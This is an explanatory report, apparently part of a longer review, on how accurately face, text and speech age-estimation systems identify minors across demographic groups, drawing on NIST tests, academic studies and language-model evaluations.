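An algorithm with a low average error can still perform much worse for some groups. In April 2025 Hanaoka named an Innovatrics algorithm as the one with the lowest overall average error in years. In the August 2025 tables, the same algorithm missed 20% of East African girls aged 17, compared with 2% of East Asian girls and 1% of East European girls. A service that chose its software by average error would have picked this algorithm, and East African girls would have been about ten times as likely as East Asian girls to go unprotected.

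### What NIST's Gini coefficient measures

NIST condenses the differences between groups into a single number, the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If xᵢ is the error rate for group i, M is the number of groups and μ is the average of their rates, then:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2M(M − 1)μ)

G is the average gap between two groups' error rates, divided by twice the average rate. It is 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if one group has all the errors. For Yoti's 2023 algorithm, the rates in the six summary groups average 9.5% and differ by an average of 10.1 percentage points, so G = 10.1 / (2 × 9.5) = 0.53.

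In a report card for a newer Innovatrics algorithm, NIST (2026) describes lower coefficients as more equitable. That is true only in a relative sense, because the formula divides by the average rate. An algorithm from the Chinese company Hangzhuo AIlu had the lowest coefficient of all 33, at 0.15, but it missed between 34% and 66% of each summary group, and the average gap between two groups was 14 percentage points. Idemia's second algorithm had a coefficient of 0.65, although it missed no more than 3% of any of these groups and the average gap was less than 2 points.

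The coefficient can also rise when the missed-minor rate falls for nearly every group. It rose from 0.50 to 0.59 for ROC and from 0.53 to 0.56 for Yoti, although East European boys were the only group in the summary whose missed-minor rate increased, by 0.3 percentage points. The coefficient rose because the average rate fell faster than the gaps between groups did.

The result also depends on which groups are included. Across boys from all six regions, Dermalog's second algorithm had a coefficient of 0.14, the lowest in the August 2025 edition. In the summary that includes girls, its coefficient was 0.45, because it missed 29% of East Asian girls but only 5% of East Asian boys. The miss rates themselves are more useful for protecting minors, because the coefficient doesn't show which group is worst off or how many of its teenagers the software misses.

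### The 2026 updates

NIST has continued to test new algorithms, and the latest update was on July 29, 2026, according to Rijo. Average errors have fallen for some of the groups whose ages earlier software estimated poorly. In April 2025, Hanaoka highlighted average errors among people aged 14 to 30, from a low of 1.8 years for East European men to a high of 3.3 years for East African women.

A new ROC algorithm then set accuracy records for three groups, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* (2026). Its average error was 2.9 years for West African women and 2.5 years for both West African men and South Asian women. The record for West African women was still more than a year worse than the figure for East European men from ten months earlier.

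In May 2026, Biometric Update reported that demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms. Dermalog's latest algorithm had the lowest missed-minor rate at a challenge age of 25, the 1.7% mentioned earlier, with a margin of error of 1 percentage point. The corresponding 2024 figures, from 4.7% to 35.3%, match NIST's averages for 17-year-olds across the twelve groups, so the 2026 figure is probably the same kind of average. If so, the best rate fell from 4.7% in 2024 to 1.9% in August 2025 and 1.7% in May 2026, though the last drop is well within the margin of error.

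The improvement was large for Dermalog, whose two earlier algorithms had averaged 13.4% and 15.2%. The press report doesn't give the new rates for each group, and they could still differ widely. If eleven groups had a rate of zero, the twelfth could have a rate of 20% and the average would still be 1.7%. Such an extreme case is unlikely, but we can't conclude from the average alone that East Asian girls, whom the previous version missed so often, are now as safe as everyone else.

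In the May update, Entrust's Onfido algorithm had a misflag rate of 6.0% for adult women and 12.8% for adult men, so it would send men to a second check about twice as often. Biometric Update describes these as the lowest and second-lowest such rates so far, but doesn't state the challenge age. Software that overestimates women's ages relative to men's would produce this difference, and would also miss more girls than boys. Without Onfido's missed-minor rates for each sex, it is unclear whether it overestimates women's ages in this way.

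No single algorithm is best for everyone. When NIST released the first results in 2024, it noted that an algorithm can perform well on some groups and poorly on others. This still seems to be true, as Singal (2026) finds in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that rankings shift with demographics, image resolution and the choice of threshold. A service therefore needs error rates for the groups among its own users, at the threshold it applies.

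### Developers' own figures and the Australian trial

Companies also publish their own results. Yoti's white papers give average errors by age, sex and band of skin tone. These are the company's claims about its own product, based on its own test images, and NIST publishes no results by skin tone to compare them with.

Developers also choose which independent results to advertise. Biometric Update reported that after the July 2025 update, Cognitec announced that it had the best average rank across both sexes and all six regions. An algorithm can rank well against its competitors and still treat groups of users unequally. Cognitec's missed 8% of East African girls aged 17 and 0.6% of East European girls, but it could rank highly for both groups because most other algorithms also did badly on East African girls.

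Australia's government commissioned a separate test, the Age Assurance Technology Trial, before introducing a minimum age of 16 for social media. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing body, ran the trial, which included tests with pupils in Australian schools, and published the results in 2025. The testers concluded that the systems performed broadly consistently across demographic groups. They found no substantial difference in outcomes for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, but acknowledged that developers had too little training data on Indigenous populations.

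This is useful evidence about people from outside NIST's six regions, but a conclusion about many systems together can hide large differences between groups within each system. In NIST's 2024 results, the missed-minor rates for 17-year-old girls, averaged over the six algorithms, were fairly similar: 15% for East Europeans, 17% for East Asians and 19% for East Africans. Yet ROC's algorithm missed 2% of the East European girls and 18% of the East African girls, while Dermalog's missed 31% and 13%. A teenager's age is checked by the one system that a service has chosen, so another system's opposite bias doesn't help her.

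### Groups with little or no data

NIST breaks down its results by age, sex and country of birth, so it reports no missed-minor or misflag rates for disabled, transgender or mixed-origin people.

The closest evidence on disabled people concerns glasses and facial movement, which may affect some of them. Four of the six algorithms in the 2024 report made larger errors when people wore glasses. Applicants had taken theirs off for the immigration portraits, so the regional results describe faces without glasses. In a one-minute video of Patrick Grother, one of the NIST researchers, the estimates of his age varied more when he talked, smiled and frowned than when he kept still.

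This suggests a possible problem for people who have involuntary facial movements or cannot easily face a camera, but does not measure it. NIST also tested the effect of turning the head, but it used videos of only 29 people and did not select them to study disability. The results also do not cover people with facial differences as a group.

Transgender teenagers are missing for another reason. NIST relies on the sex in official records, which may not match a person's gender or appearance. With Yoti's 2023 algorithm, the missed-minor rate for 17-year-old East Europeans was 19% for girls and 0.3% for boys. These figures don't show what the rate would be for a transgender boy or girl.

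People of mixed origin are missing largely because the regional groups deliberately exclude countries with a lot of immigration from other continents. This makes the groups easier to interpret, but it removes many of the places where people with parents from different continents are most common. Averaging two regions' error rates would not fill the gap, because the rate for people with a Nigerian mother and a Polish father may not be halfway between the rates for the two regions.

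## Why face estimates err differently by group, and what retraining can fix

Age estimators make larger errors for some groups partly because of the photographs and labels that developers train them on, and better training can reduce those errors. But facial appearance also seems to track age less closely in some groups than in others, and retraining can do little about that. Researchers have isolated only a few of the suspected causes by experiment, and developers usually train on images they own or choose, which makes it hard for outsiders to explain the gaps in any one product.

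### How developers train an age estimator

An age estimator is a neural network that estimates a person's age from a photograph. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* describes SwinAge, an estimator with a typical design, trained on 1.45 million photographs from India's national identity programme. It finds the face, locates the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, and then rotates and scales the picture until those five points match a template. A large network converts the aligned picture into features, numbers that describe patterns in the face, and a smaller network estimates the age from them.

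During training, the software compares each estimate with a labelled age and calculates a loss, a number that grows with the error. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss. The simplest loss is the squared error. Some estimators predict a probability for each age or age band rather than a single age, then use the average weighted by those probabilities as the estimate.

Group differences can enter at every step. Low contrast makes a face harder to find, and alignment distorts faces turned to the side. SwinAge gets its features from a large network that was trained to recognise people, and its developers left that network unchanged. If such a network was trained on few faces from some population, its features may not capture signs of age in that population.

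The loss also favours large groups. If group g supplies a share p of the images and has an average loss L, then:

total loss = Σ p_g × L_g

APPA-REAL, a research collection of 7,591 photographs, contains 6,686 white faces and 231 Black ones. An improvement on white faces therefore lowers the total loss 29 times as much as an equal improvement on Black faces.

SwinAge's loss adds another possible problem. For an error of e years, it is:

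loss = (1 − λ) × e²/2 + λ × (1 − exp(−e² / 2σ²))

Here σ is 3 years, and λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, a nine-year error changes the network about one-eighteenth as much as a three-year error. This keeps wrongly recorded birth dates from distorting the model, but it could also make the model slow to improve on a group whose ages it gets badly wrong. This risk is inferred from the formula, not measured.

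### Too few teenagers in the training images

With a squared-error loss, the best estimate for faces that the network can't tell apart is their average age. Suppose it can't distinguish some of a group's 16-year-olds from its 24-year-olds. If the training images contain equal numbers of both, the best estimate is 20. If only one image in ten shows a 16-year-old, the best estimate is 23.2, and the network overestimates these teenagers' ages by more than seven years.

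The number of teenagers from each group in the training data matters, not just the total number of faces from that group. A company could collect equal numbers of African and European faces and still overestimate the ages of African teenagers if most of its African faces belong to adults.

This is a plausible explanation for some of the gaps in NIST's tests, but NIST did not test it. Hanaoka and colleagues say only that AI models are "widely held to underperform" on groups that are scarce in the training data. Neurotechnology's newer algorithm misses far fewer West African boys than its 2023 version did, so even a very large gap can be fixed. The results don't show whether the improvement came from new images, new labels or a new design.

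The number of training images from a group is, by itself, a poor predictor of the error in that group's age estimates. *The Impact of Demographic Composition in UTKFace and APPA-REAL Datasets on Fairness* (Panić, 2025) proposes a rough rule that a group's expected error is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of images. For APPA-REAL, this rule would make the error for Black faces 5.4 times the error for white faces. *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression* (Jacques Junior, Ozcinar and colleagues, 2019) reports that a network trained on APPA-REAL had errors of 7.7 years for Black faces and 7.4 years for white faces, a difference of 4%. Much of what a network learns from one group's faces evidently carries over to another's.

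Errors also differ by age band. *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images* (2025) reports smaller errors for people aged 15 to 24 than for some older bands with about as many training images, and attributes this mainly to differences in appearance.

### True age and apparent age

A label may record a person's true age, the age they declared, or how old they look to others. SwinAge's labels are declared birth dates, so its published accuracy measures agreement with the official record, including any false dates in it. For UTKFace, a research collection of about 23,700 photographs, an algorithm estimated the ages and people then checked them, according to *Analysis of Race and Gender Bias in Deep Age Estimation Models* (Puc, Štruc and Grm, 2020). A new model that agrees with UTKFace may therefore partly be reproducing an older algorithm's estimates.

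The APPA-REAL dataset gives both each person's true age and their apparent age, which comes from people's guesses. *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (2026) notes that the two match quite well on average, but describes apparent age as subjective and often biased. Opposite errors for different groups can cancel out in that average. If raters see Black children as older than they are, a model trained on those ratings can learn the same error.

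Developers still have a reason to use raters' guesses. Jacques Junior and colleagues trained the same network once on apparent ages (the raters' guesses) and once on true ages, then tested both versions against true ages. The average error was 7.5 years with apparent ages and 7.9 with true ages. Training on apparent ages avoids confusing examples, such as a 30-year-old who looks 45 but is labeled 30. The lower average error does not show that every group benefited.

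Their final model, trained on both kinds of label, shows how the source of the error can differ between groups:

| Group | Share of training images | Error against true age (years) | Error against apparent age (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50.7% | 6.55 | 6.27 |
| Women | 49.3% | 8.11 | 5.99 |
| White | 86.6% | 7.40 | 6.21 |
| Asian | 10.4% | 6.59 | 5.36 |
| Black | 3.0% | 7.73 | 5.30 |

The model predicted apparent age, or how old a person looks, slightly better for women than for men, but its error in predicting true age was 1.6 years larger for women. The larger error therefore seems to come from the difference between how old women looked and how old they were. Black faces showed the same pattern, with the smallest error of any group for apparent age and the largest for true age. Jacques Junior and colleagues attribute the larger error to the small number of Black faces in training,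 but a shortage of images should have made apparent age harder to predict too. The figures for Black faces are uncertain because the collection contains so few of them.

Training on birth dates doesn't remove this problem, since the photograph still shows only how old a person looks. In its developers' test on APPA-REAL, SwinAge's estimates differed from apparent age by an average of 4.2 years and from true age by 4.8 years.

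### Differences in how faces mature

Faces may also mature and age differently across populations. Jacques Junior and colleagues suggest this as a reason their results varied by race, citing dermatological research on skin and facial structure. Their experiment did not test this explanation, and raters' habits or the choice of photographs could produce the same pattern.

If 16-year-olds in one group vary more in physical maturity than those in another, estimates of their ages will also vary more, however many images the developer collects. A better network could use signs of age that people overlook, but it can't use information that isn't in the photograph. This explanation is still conjecture for teenagers.

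### Cameras and skin tone

A camera records less detail in a dark or badly exposed face, so poor lighting could harm people with darker skin more than others. The best evidence comes from face recognition, the related task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Kotwal and Marcel, 2025) describes tests in which the amount of light that skin reflects predicted performance gaps better than race did. Low reflectance can reduce contrast and make the face harder to detect.

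NIST compared age estimates from office portraits and webcam pictures of the same people, so differences between the people can't explain the change in accuracy. With Dermalog's 2023 algorithm, the error for East African women was typically 3.9 years larger on the webcam pictures, although 24% of the women got a better estimate from the webcam pictures. The conditions of the photograph therefore matter, but NIST did not analyze in detail whether sharpness, exposure or the angle of the head was responsible.

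Puc and colleagues' results also suggest that the photographs matter more than race itself. When they tested ready-made models on the APPA-REAL collection, the average error was 8.2 years for Black faces and 7.4 for white faces. On UTKFace, it was 7.5 years for Black faces and 9.0 for white faces. This reversal would be unlikely if dark skin always made age harder to estimate, though the two collections' different racial categories may explain part of it.

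Computer-generated faces allow a cleaner test because researchers can change skin colour while keeping other features roughly constant. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) did this for a related task. Skin colour had a significant effect in ordinary photographs but not in the controlled experiment, where hair length, facial hair and age had effects. A similar experiment on age estimators would help show how much of an apparent skin-colour effect comes from hair, lighting or other factors that vary with skin colour.

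### Makeup, glasses and expression

*Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) found in experiments that cosmetic cues alone can shift a child's estimated age. The shift was larger for girls than for boys and varied by race.

It is less clear how much of the usual gap in error between the sexes comes from makeup. The SwinAge paper and Puc and colleagues both suggest it as a cause, but NIST did not measure its effect. In APPA-REAL, Jacques Junior and colleagues found almost the same error for people with makeup (7.35 years) and without it (7.33). The two groups were different people, so the comparison doesn't isolate makeup's effect, but it gives little support to the idea that makeup explains most of the gap.

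The evidence on glasses is better. NIST compared 16,677 pairs of photos, one with glasses and one without, of 9,181 travellers aged 14 to 36. With glasses, Dermalog's and Incode's algorithms overestimated age by more for both sexes, while Yoti's did so only for women. ROC's algorithm overestimated by less. So glasses could make a teenager more likely to pass an age check that uses one algorithm and less likely to pass a check that uses another.

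Jacques Junior and colleagues found an average error of 7.6 years for happy faces and 7.0 for neutral ones. This comparison was also between different people, so it doesn't establish that expression caused the difference.

### Does balanced data close the gap?

Comparing errors for men and women is a good test of whether balanced data evens out errors, because several collections already have nearly equal numbers of both. APPA-REAL is one of them, yet Jacques Junior and colleagues' model still had a larger error for women. SwinAge had an average error of 2.8 years for males and 3.1 for females on a test set of 97,199 male and 94,871 female subjects. The gap was widest between ages 15 and 20. The training images came from the same pool and probably had a similar balance.

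Imbalance may still widen the gap between groups. On MORPH II, a collection of police photographs in which 85% of the subjects are male, SwinAge's errors were 2.1 years for men and 2.7 for women. That gap is more than twice as wide as the one in the Indian photographs, although the two sets of photographs also differ in other ways.

Puc and colleagues' study, now mainly of historical interest because its models were much less accurate than current ones, separates the training data from the design of the network. Two of its three models learned age from the same collection, with 14 men for every 10 women. On APPA-REAL, their results were:

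- WideResNet: 6.9 years for men and 8.0 for women
- FaceNet: 7.7 years for men and 7.95 for women

The gap in error between men and women was about four times as wide in the first model as in FaceNet, even though both were trained on the same faces and ages. FaceNet had also been pretrained on face recognition. But its gap was smaller almost entirely because it did worse on men, and it was barely more accurate on women. The third model, a WideResNet, was trained on a version of UTKFace with nearly equal numbers of men and women. Its gap was 1.3 years, slightly wider than the 1.1 years for the model trained on a less balanced version.

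In *Ethnic Representation Matters*, Panić and colleagues (2024) changed the ethnic makeup of the training data. They trained a network on more than 30 versions of each of two image collections, APPA-REAL and UTKFace. In some versions they repeated images from smaller groups (oversampling), and in others they removed images of white people. They then measured how much the average error varied between white, Black and Asian faces.

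Oversampling did not reliably make the errors more equal. Each Black face in APPA-REAL would have to appear about 29 times to match the number of white faces, and this would add no new people. In a reanalysis of the results, Panić argues that fully equalising group sizes this way can widen the gaps in error because the network fits the repeated images too closely. Removing some white faces often made the errors more equal, but it discards information. Cutting every group in APPA-REAL to 231 images would leave 693 of the original 7,591, so Panić favours moderate cuts.

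This is the most direct evidence here against relying on balanced data, but the researchers placed UTKFace's Indian faces in the Black category, where they made up almost half of the total. Their measure also compares average errors, so it can't show how many teenagers a service would miss. Panić concludes that data matters more for fairness than network design, but Puc and colleagues' two models are a counterexample, at least for sex.

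Studies of related tasks have found similar results. Kotwal and Marcel report a consensus that balanced training data narrows the gaps in face recognition to some extent but does not close them. In one study they review, a dataset with extra African faces reduced racial gaps more than a racially balanced one did. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) found that training a sex classifier on balanced data raised its accuracy for women aged 60 to 69 from 57.9% to 63.2%. Its accuracy for white women fell from 79.2% to 78.5%, and overall accuracy also fell slightly.

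### New images, real and synthetic

Photographs of new faces should help more than copies of existing ones, but collecting them creates privacy and security risks. *Facial Age Estimation* (2025), a research roadmap, points out that a technology meant to reduce the collection of personal data needs many photographs of children and minorities to work fairly. Those photographs could leak or make impersonation easier. Some groups also have too few images to measure how large the error is. SwinAge's test set included only 26 transgender people, too few for its developers to report a separate error rate.

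Synthetic faces avoid some of the privacy risk. *Conditional Data Synthesis Augmentation* (2025) used generated images to balance the ethnic groups in UTKFace. The overall root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, fell 6%, from 9.81 to 9.22 years, with no loss of average accuracy. This overall figure doesn't show whether the gap between ethnic groups narrowed.

### Reweighting and the worst-served group

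Developers can also keep all the images and make those from small groups count for more. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025), a study of software that recognises facial expressions, uses a simple weight:

weight for a group = images in the smallest group ÷ images in this group

In APPA-REAL, each Black face would have a weight of 1, each Asian face 0.34 and each white face 0.035, so the three groups would contribute equally to the total weight. For age checks, the groups should combine ethnicity with age, because weighting by ethnicity alone will not correct a shortage of Black teenagers in particular.

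Reweighting makes training less stable because a few images have a large influence. By a standard formula for weighted samples, these weights would make the 7,591 photographs equivalent to about 1,500 equally weighted ones. *GroupFace* (2024) uses a more flexible method, which adjusts how strictly the training separates each age group from the others. This method is designed for ages with few images, so it would not necessarily help an ethnic group with few images.

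Another approach, called GroupDRO, trains for the worst-served group by minimising the largest loss of any group rather than the average loss, as Sarridis and colleagues explain. It needs group labels for the training images, and it may produce larger errors for everyone else to achieve a small gain for the worst-served group.

A related method adds a penalty for differences in error between groups. In a Stanford student project, *Reducing Bias in a Facial Gender and Age Predictor*, Irish and Tandon tried such a penalty along with reweighting and altered images, and reported fairer age estimates on UTKFace. This is weak evidence for commercial systems. The penalty is also flawed because if two groups have errors of 3 and 5 years, raising the first to 5 removes the difference without helping anyone.

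### Correction after training

Without retraining the model, a developer can also subtract a group's average overestimate from the estimate for each of its members. Like a separate cut-off for the group, this corrects the bias but not the spread of the errors, and it requires the service to know each user's group.

Earlier researchers had used this kind of correction to lower the estimated ages of women, because raters tended to overestimate them. Jacques Junior and colleagues built the correction into the network, which received each person's sex, race, expression and makeup along with the photograph. Adding this information reduced the average error only from 7.52 to 7.48 years. Training the network to predict apparent age and then correct it towards true age reduced the error further, to 7.36 years, and narrowed the gap between men and women from 1.65 to 1.56 years. The error fell for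 both sexes, but most of the gap remained.

A correction also has to vary with age if the software overestimates younger people's ages and underestimates older people's, as Neurotechnology's 2023 algorithm did for East Asian women. Subtracting the same number from every estimate would reduce the overestimate at 16 but worsen the underestimate at 30. The service doesn't know a woman's true age, so it has to choose the correction from the estimate. This algorithm gave nearly the same estimate at 16 as at 22, so a correction can't separate 16-year-olds from 22-year-olds.

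## How age is guessed from writing and speech, and how well

A chatbot usually has no photograph of its user, so it has to guess age from the account's history, the words the person types or, in voice mode, the sound of their speech. From one conversation or a few seconds of speech, current models often do no better than a rule that assigns everyone the same age. They do better when several clues about a person's life suggest a similar age.

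### Clues in words and voices

Apart from a stated age, the best clues are facts about a person's daily life. Timetables, homework and parents who take away phones suggest a teenager, while rent, shift work and children suggest an adult. Vocabulary, spelling, slang and sentence length also vary with age, but they vary with the occasion too, since the same teenager writes differently to a friend than to an examiner.

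*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, ranked clues to age by strength to find Reddit posts by 13- to 17-year-olds. An OpenAI model was told to treat a stated age, attendance at middle or high school, and parental control as strong clues. Homework, exams, prom and bullying counted for less, and slang or an emotional tone was never enough alone. To be included, a post that didn't directly state the poster's age needed one very strong clue and a moderate one, or at least three moderate ones. The researchers did not verify the posters' ages, so the method's accuracy is unknown.

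*GraphProfiler* (2026) tests how much an attacker could learn from someone's posts. Its instructions for guessing age put stated ages first, then timeline clues such as a graduation year or the ages of the person's children. They forbid guesses based only on writing style or apparent maturity.

Even a strong clue can suggest the wrong age. A question about tomorrow's chemistry test could come from a pupil, a parent or a teacher, and a story about school bullies could be an adult's memory from twenty years ago.

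Speech adds pitch, speed and articulation to the clues available in text. Children's voices are higher than adults', and young children pronounce some sounds less precisely. A voice chatbot can combine these clues with what the user says.

### From blogs and tweets to language models

Researchers were guessing age from text, a task they call author profiling, long before chatbots. According to *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022), early work on blogs found that word use varied with age but average sentence length did not. PAN, a series of text-analysis contests, included author-profiling tasks each year from 2013 to 2015. The first system to classify bloggers as under or over 18 used simple features, such as character counts, and information from outside the text, such as the number of friends.

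Dong Nguyen and colleagues studied Dutch Twitter users in 2013. They labelled users' ages by hand and trained a logistic regression, a statistical model that weights each word and converts the total into a probability for each age group. Older users wrote longer sentences and used fewer pronouns. According to *Probabilistic Inference of Twitter Users' Age based on What They Follow* (2016), the method worked well for young people, but the language of people over 30 was too similar to tell their ages apart.

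That is encouraging for a cut-off of 18, but these methods needed a lot of text. Nguyen and colleagues' model covered only people with more than ten Dutch tweets, and *ReportAGE* (2021) describes other models that used 200 or 1,000 tweets per person. Many users have not written that much, since the median user among 700 million Twitter accounts had posted four tweets.

Anyone can ask a large language model how old a writer is, without training it for the task. The model may also adapt to a user's apparent age without being asked. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested models on the same questions in three ways: with no sign that a child was asking, with wording that implied a child, and with an instruction that the user was aged 7 to 11. Compared with no sign of a child, the implied child raised the models' scores for child-appropriate answers by 0.89 points and the stated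 age raised them by 1.67, so wording alone had about half the effect of stating the age. The models may have responded directly to the childlike wording without estimating the user's age.

Researchers have used probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to look for an estimate of the user's age. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that a probe could identify a user's age group with 98% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reanalysed the same conversations and also got 98%, using counts of words and letter sequences without a language model. The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model had estimated the user's age, though it may have done so.

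Language models wrote those conversations while playing users of a given age, so the text contained age clues by design. When the word-count classifier was trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's, its accuracy fell to 88%. It had partly learned the first model's style, which is a reason to be cautious about any test on synthetic conversations.

### How much text a guess needs

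Age is much harder to guess from real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.6, a strong open-weight model, on 7,481 conversations between volunteers and chatbots. The model had to choose the volunteer's age group from three options, using each conversation alone. It scored 50.5%, while always choosing the largest group would have scored 52.8%. It chose the 18 to 34 group too often.

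Age guesses improve slowly as a model sees more of a person's text. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their age or other personal characteristics, then used Meta's Llama 3.3 to place each person in one of four age brackets. The model chose the right bracket for 43% of people from the first twentieth of their history and for 52% from the full history. Always answering "25–34" would have been right for 40%, so the early messages added only about three percentage points.

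When the model was wrong, it tended to guess too young. It identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over, and its explanations listed interests such as modern software as signs of a young user.

Neither study included minors, and telling a 24-year-old from a 25-year-old is harder than telling a child from an adult. Removing stated ages also made Zaman and Garimella's task harder than a chatbot's, but by the study's classification, only about one message in 200 stated the sender's age.

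### A teenager who writes formally

When a text contains few facts about its writer, a model may guess age from style. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which was written by a boy of 17, which by a woman of 28 and which by a man of 45. The boy had written the most formal and cautious answer, and the 45-year-old had joked about ice-hockey tickets.

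Random matching would attribute the boy's answer to an adult two-thirds of the time. DeepSeek V4 attributed it to an adult in 90% of sessions, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o in 81%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 29% and Claude Fable 5 in 8%. The task was much harder when the models had to name an age without seeing the three options. Gemini did best, coming within three years of the boy's age in 33% of attempts, while three models never came that close.

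For five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong, so a service could not safely use it to pick out doubtful cases for a second check. Reminding the models that people adapt their writing to their readers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% across the three answers, but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models.

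Lee used only these three texts, chosen because they contradict the stereotype, so the percentages do not estimate how often models misjudge teenagers. They do show that some models can mistake formal writing for a sign of maturity, so a teenager who writes formally may lose protection.

### Detecting minors in longer conversations

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of telling minors from adults in chat, in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*. They built 8,328 Chinese dialogues, largely synthetic. They based about half on anonymised requests for emotional support and the rest on topics from school textbooks and adult courses.

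The adults were deliberately hard to tell from teenagers. Some were university students or preparing for professional exams, and others were young adults with problems much like an adolescent's. Every dialogue used for training or tuning contained an explicit sign of the speaker's stage of life, but the 1,665 test dialogues, half of them by minors, contained no direct statement of age or school stage.

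Zhang and colleagues built a "harness" around an unmodified language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The harness is software that controls what the model receives and checks what it returns. It attaches each clue to a speaker and sets aside clues about other people and clues from old memories or quoted text. It also retrieves up to three similar training dialogues to check for consistency. The model must support its answer with words found in the conversation. A second model proposed changes to the harness, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those that passed a set of checks on separate validation dialogues.

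The main measures are average precision and F1. Precision is the share of people flagged as minors who are minors, and recall is the share of minors whom the system flags. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Average precision is the precision averaged as recall rises, with the dialogues ranked by the model's confidence that the speaker is a minor. It therefore doesn't depend on a single cut-off. The missed-minor and misflag rates in the table follow from the published precision and recall.

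| Method | Average precision | F1 | Missed-minor rate | Misflag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese RoBERTa, a small trained text classifier | 81.5% | 65.4% | 36% | 31% |
| Aegis-Guard, a trained safety model | 84.2% | 66.4% | 47% | 6% |
| Aegis-Guard with the harness | 87.4% | 78.5% | 27% | 12% |
| Gemini asked directly | 88.2% | 85.6% | 12% | 18% |
| Gemini with the harness | 95.7% | 92.0% | 10% | 6% |

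The harness raised Gemini's average precision by 7.60 percentage points and its F1 by 6.37. Most of the benefit went to adults. The share wrongly flagged as minors fell by about two-thirds, while the share of minors it missed fell by only 2 points.

Precision would be much lower on a service with fewer minors. If 100 of every 1,000 users were minors, then at these error rates the system would flag about 90 of them and about 56 of the 900 adults. Nearly four in ten flagged users would be adults, compared with about one in sixteen on the test set.

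When a dialogue contains too little evidence, the system labels the speaker "not a minor". Zhang and colleagues say that this label does not verify that the speaker is an adult, and suggest that a real service could ask the user or apply a cautious policy. A service that adopted the label as is would leave the teenagers who reveal least about themselves unprotected. OpenAI's stated rule for ChatGPT is to give the safer settings to users whose age is uncertain. The study does not report how many minors the system missed for lack of evidence, so the effect of treating these speakers as minors instead is unknown.

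People also found some of the dialogues hard. Fifty adults judged 40 of the test dialogues, weighted towards difficult ones, and averaged 72.6%. The system scored 60.0%, 77.5% and 65.0% on the same dialogues in three runs, compared with 92% on the full test set.

The study reports no results by sex, region or dialect. The reanalysis of the probes suggests that its synthetic dialogues may be easier to classify than real ones. The small text classifier did poorly, which shows that the word patterns in the training dialogues were not enough to infer age here, but not that real teenagers would be as recognisable as generated ones.

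### Estimating children's ages from speech

Human listeners can estimate a child's age from isolated syllables with an average error of about 1.8 years, according to earlier research cited in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026). Stewart, Kraus and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models that accept audio could also estimate children's ages from speech. They used two sets of recordings, one of 28 children aged 5 to 10 using voice assistants and one of 250 children aged about 8 to 11 talking in science lessons. For each recording, they asked the models whether the speaker was over 13, whether the speaker was over 18, and how old the speaker was, repeating each question so that it was asked three times.

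All the children were under 13, so every "yes" to the first question was a mistake. The models that answered placed a child over 13 in between 2.5% and 42.5% of audio responses, depending on the model and the recordings. The next table gives these rates for the 250 schoolchildren. The transcripts contain the same speech as the recordings.

| Model | Audio, 30 seconds | Audio, 6 seconds | Transcript, 30 seconds | Transcript, 6 seconds |
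|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 15.5% | 51.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 42.5% | 51.7% | 12.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 5.0% | 29.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

Given the longer transcripts, Gemini and GPT-4o each guessed that the children were over 13 in more than half of their responses. The voice evidently carries information about age that the words lack. Many voice products still lose that information by converting speech to text before passing it to a language model.

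Shortening the audio from 30 seconds to 6 made all three models worse. Shortening the transcripts had less consistent effects, and the results for the short transcripts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Gemini's average estimate rose from 11.3 to 16.2 years, and it placed the children over 18 in 52.5% of its responses. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the over-13 question less often, but the share of its numerical estimates at 13 or above rose from about 10% to 28%. Nemotron almost never answered "yes" to that question, but its average estimate for the short transcripts was 22.4 years.

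The models' estimates did contain some information about age. In the recordings of scripted speech from the 28 younger children, Gemini's estimates had a correlation of 0.54 with true age. But its average error was 1.5 years, larger than the 1.1 years that would come from guessing 7 for every child.

Asking the model two questions reduced the errors. When a service treated a speaker as over 13 only if the model both answered "yes" and estimated an age of at least 13, the error rate on audio fell below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and recordings. This stricter test can only increase the number of adults whom a service misflags. The study could not measure that increase because it included no adults, and a model that answered "no" to everything would have scored perfectly.

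The recordings also leave out 13- to 17-year-olds, so they don't show how well a model could apply a cut-off of 18 to people near that age. Stewart and colleagues give no results by sex or dialect, and all the speech is American English.

### Repeated attempts

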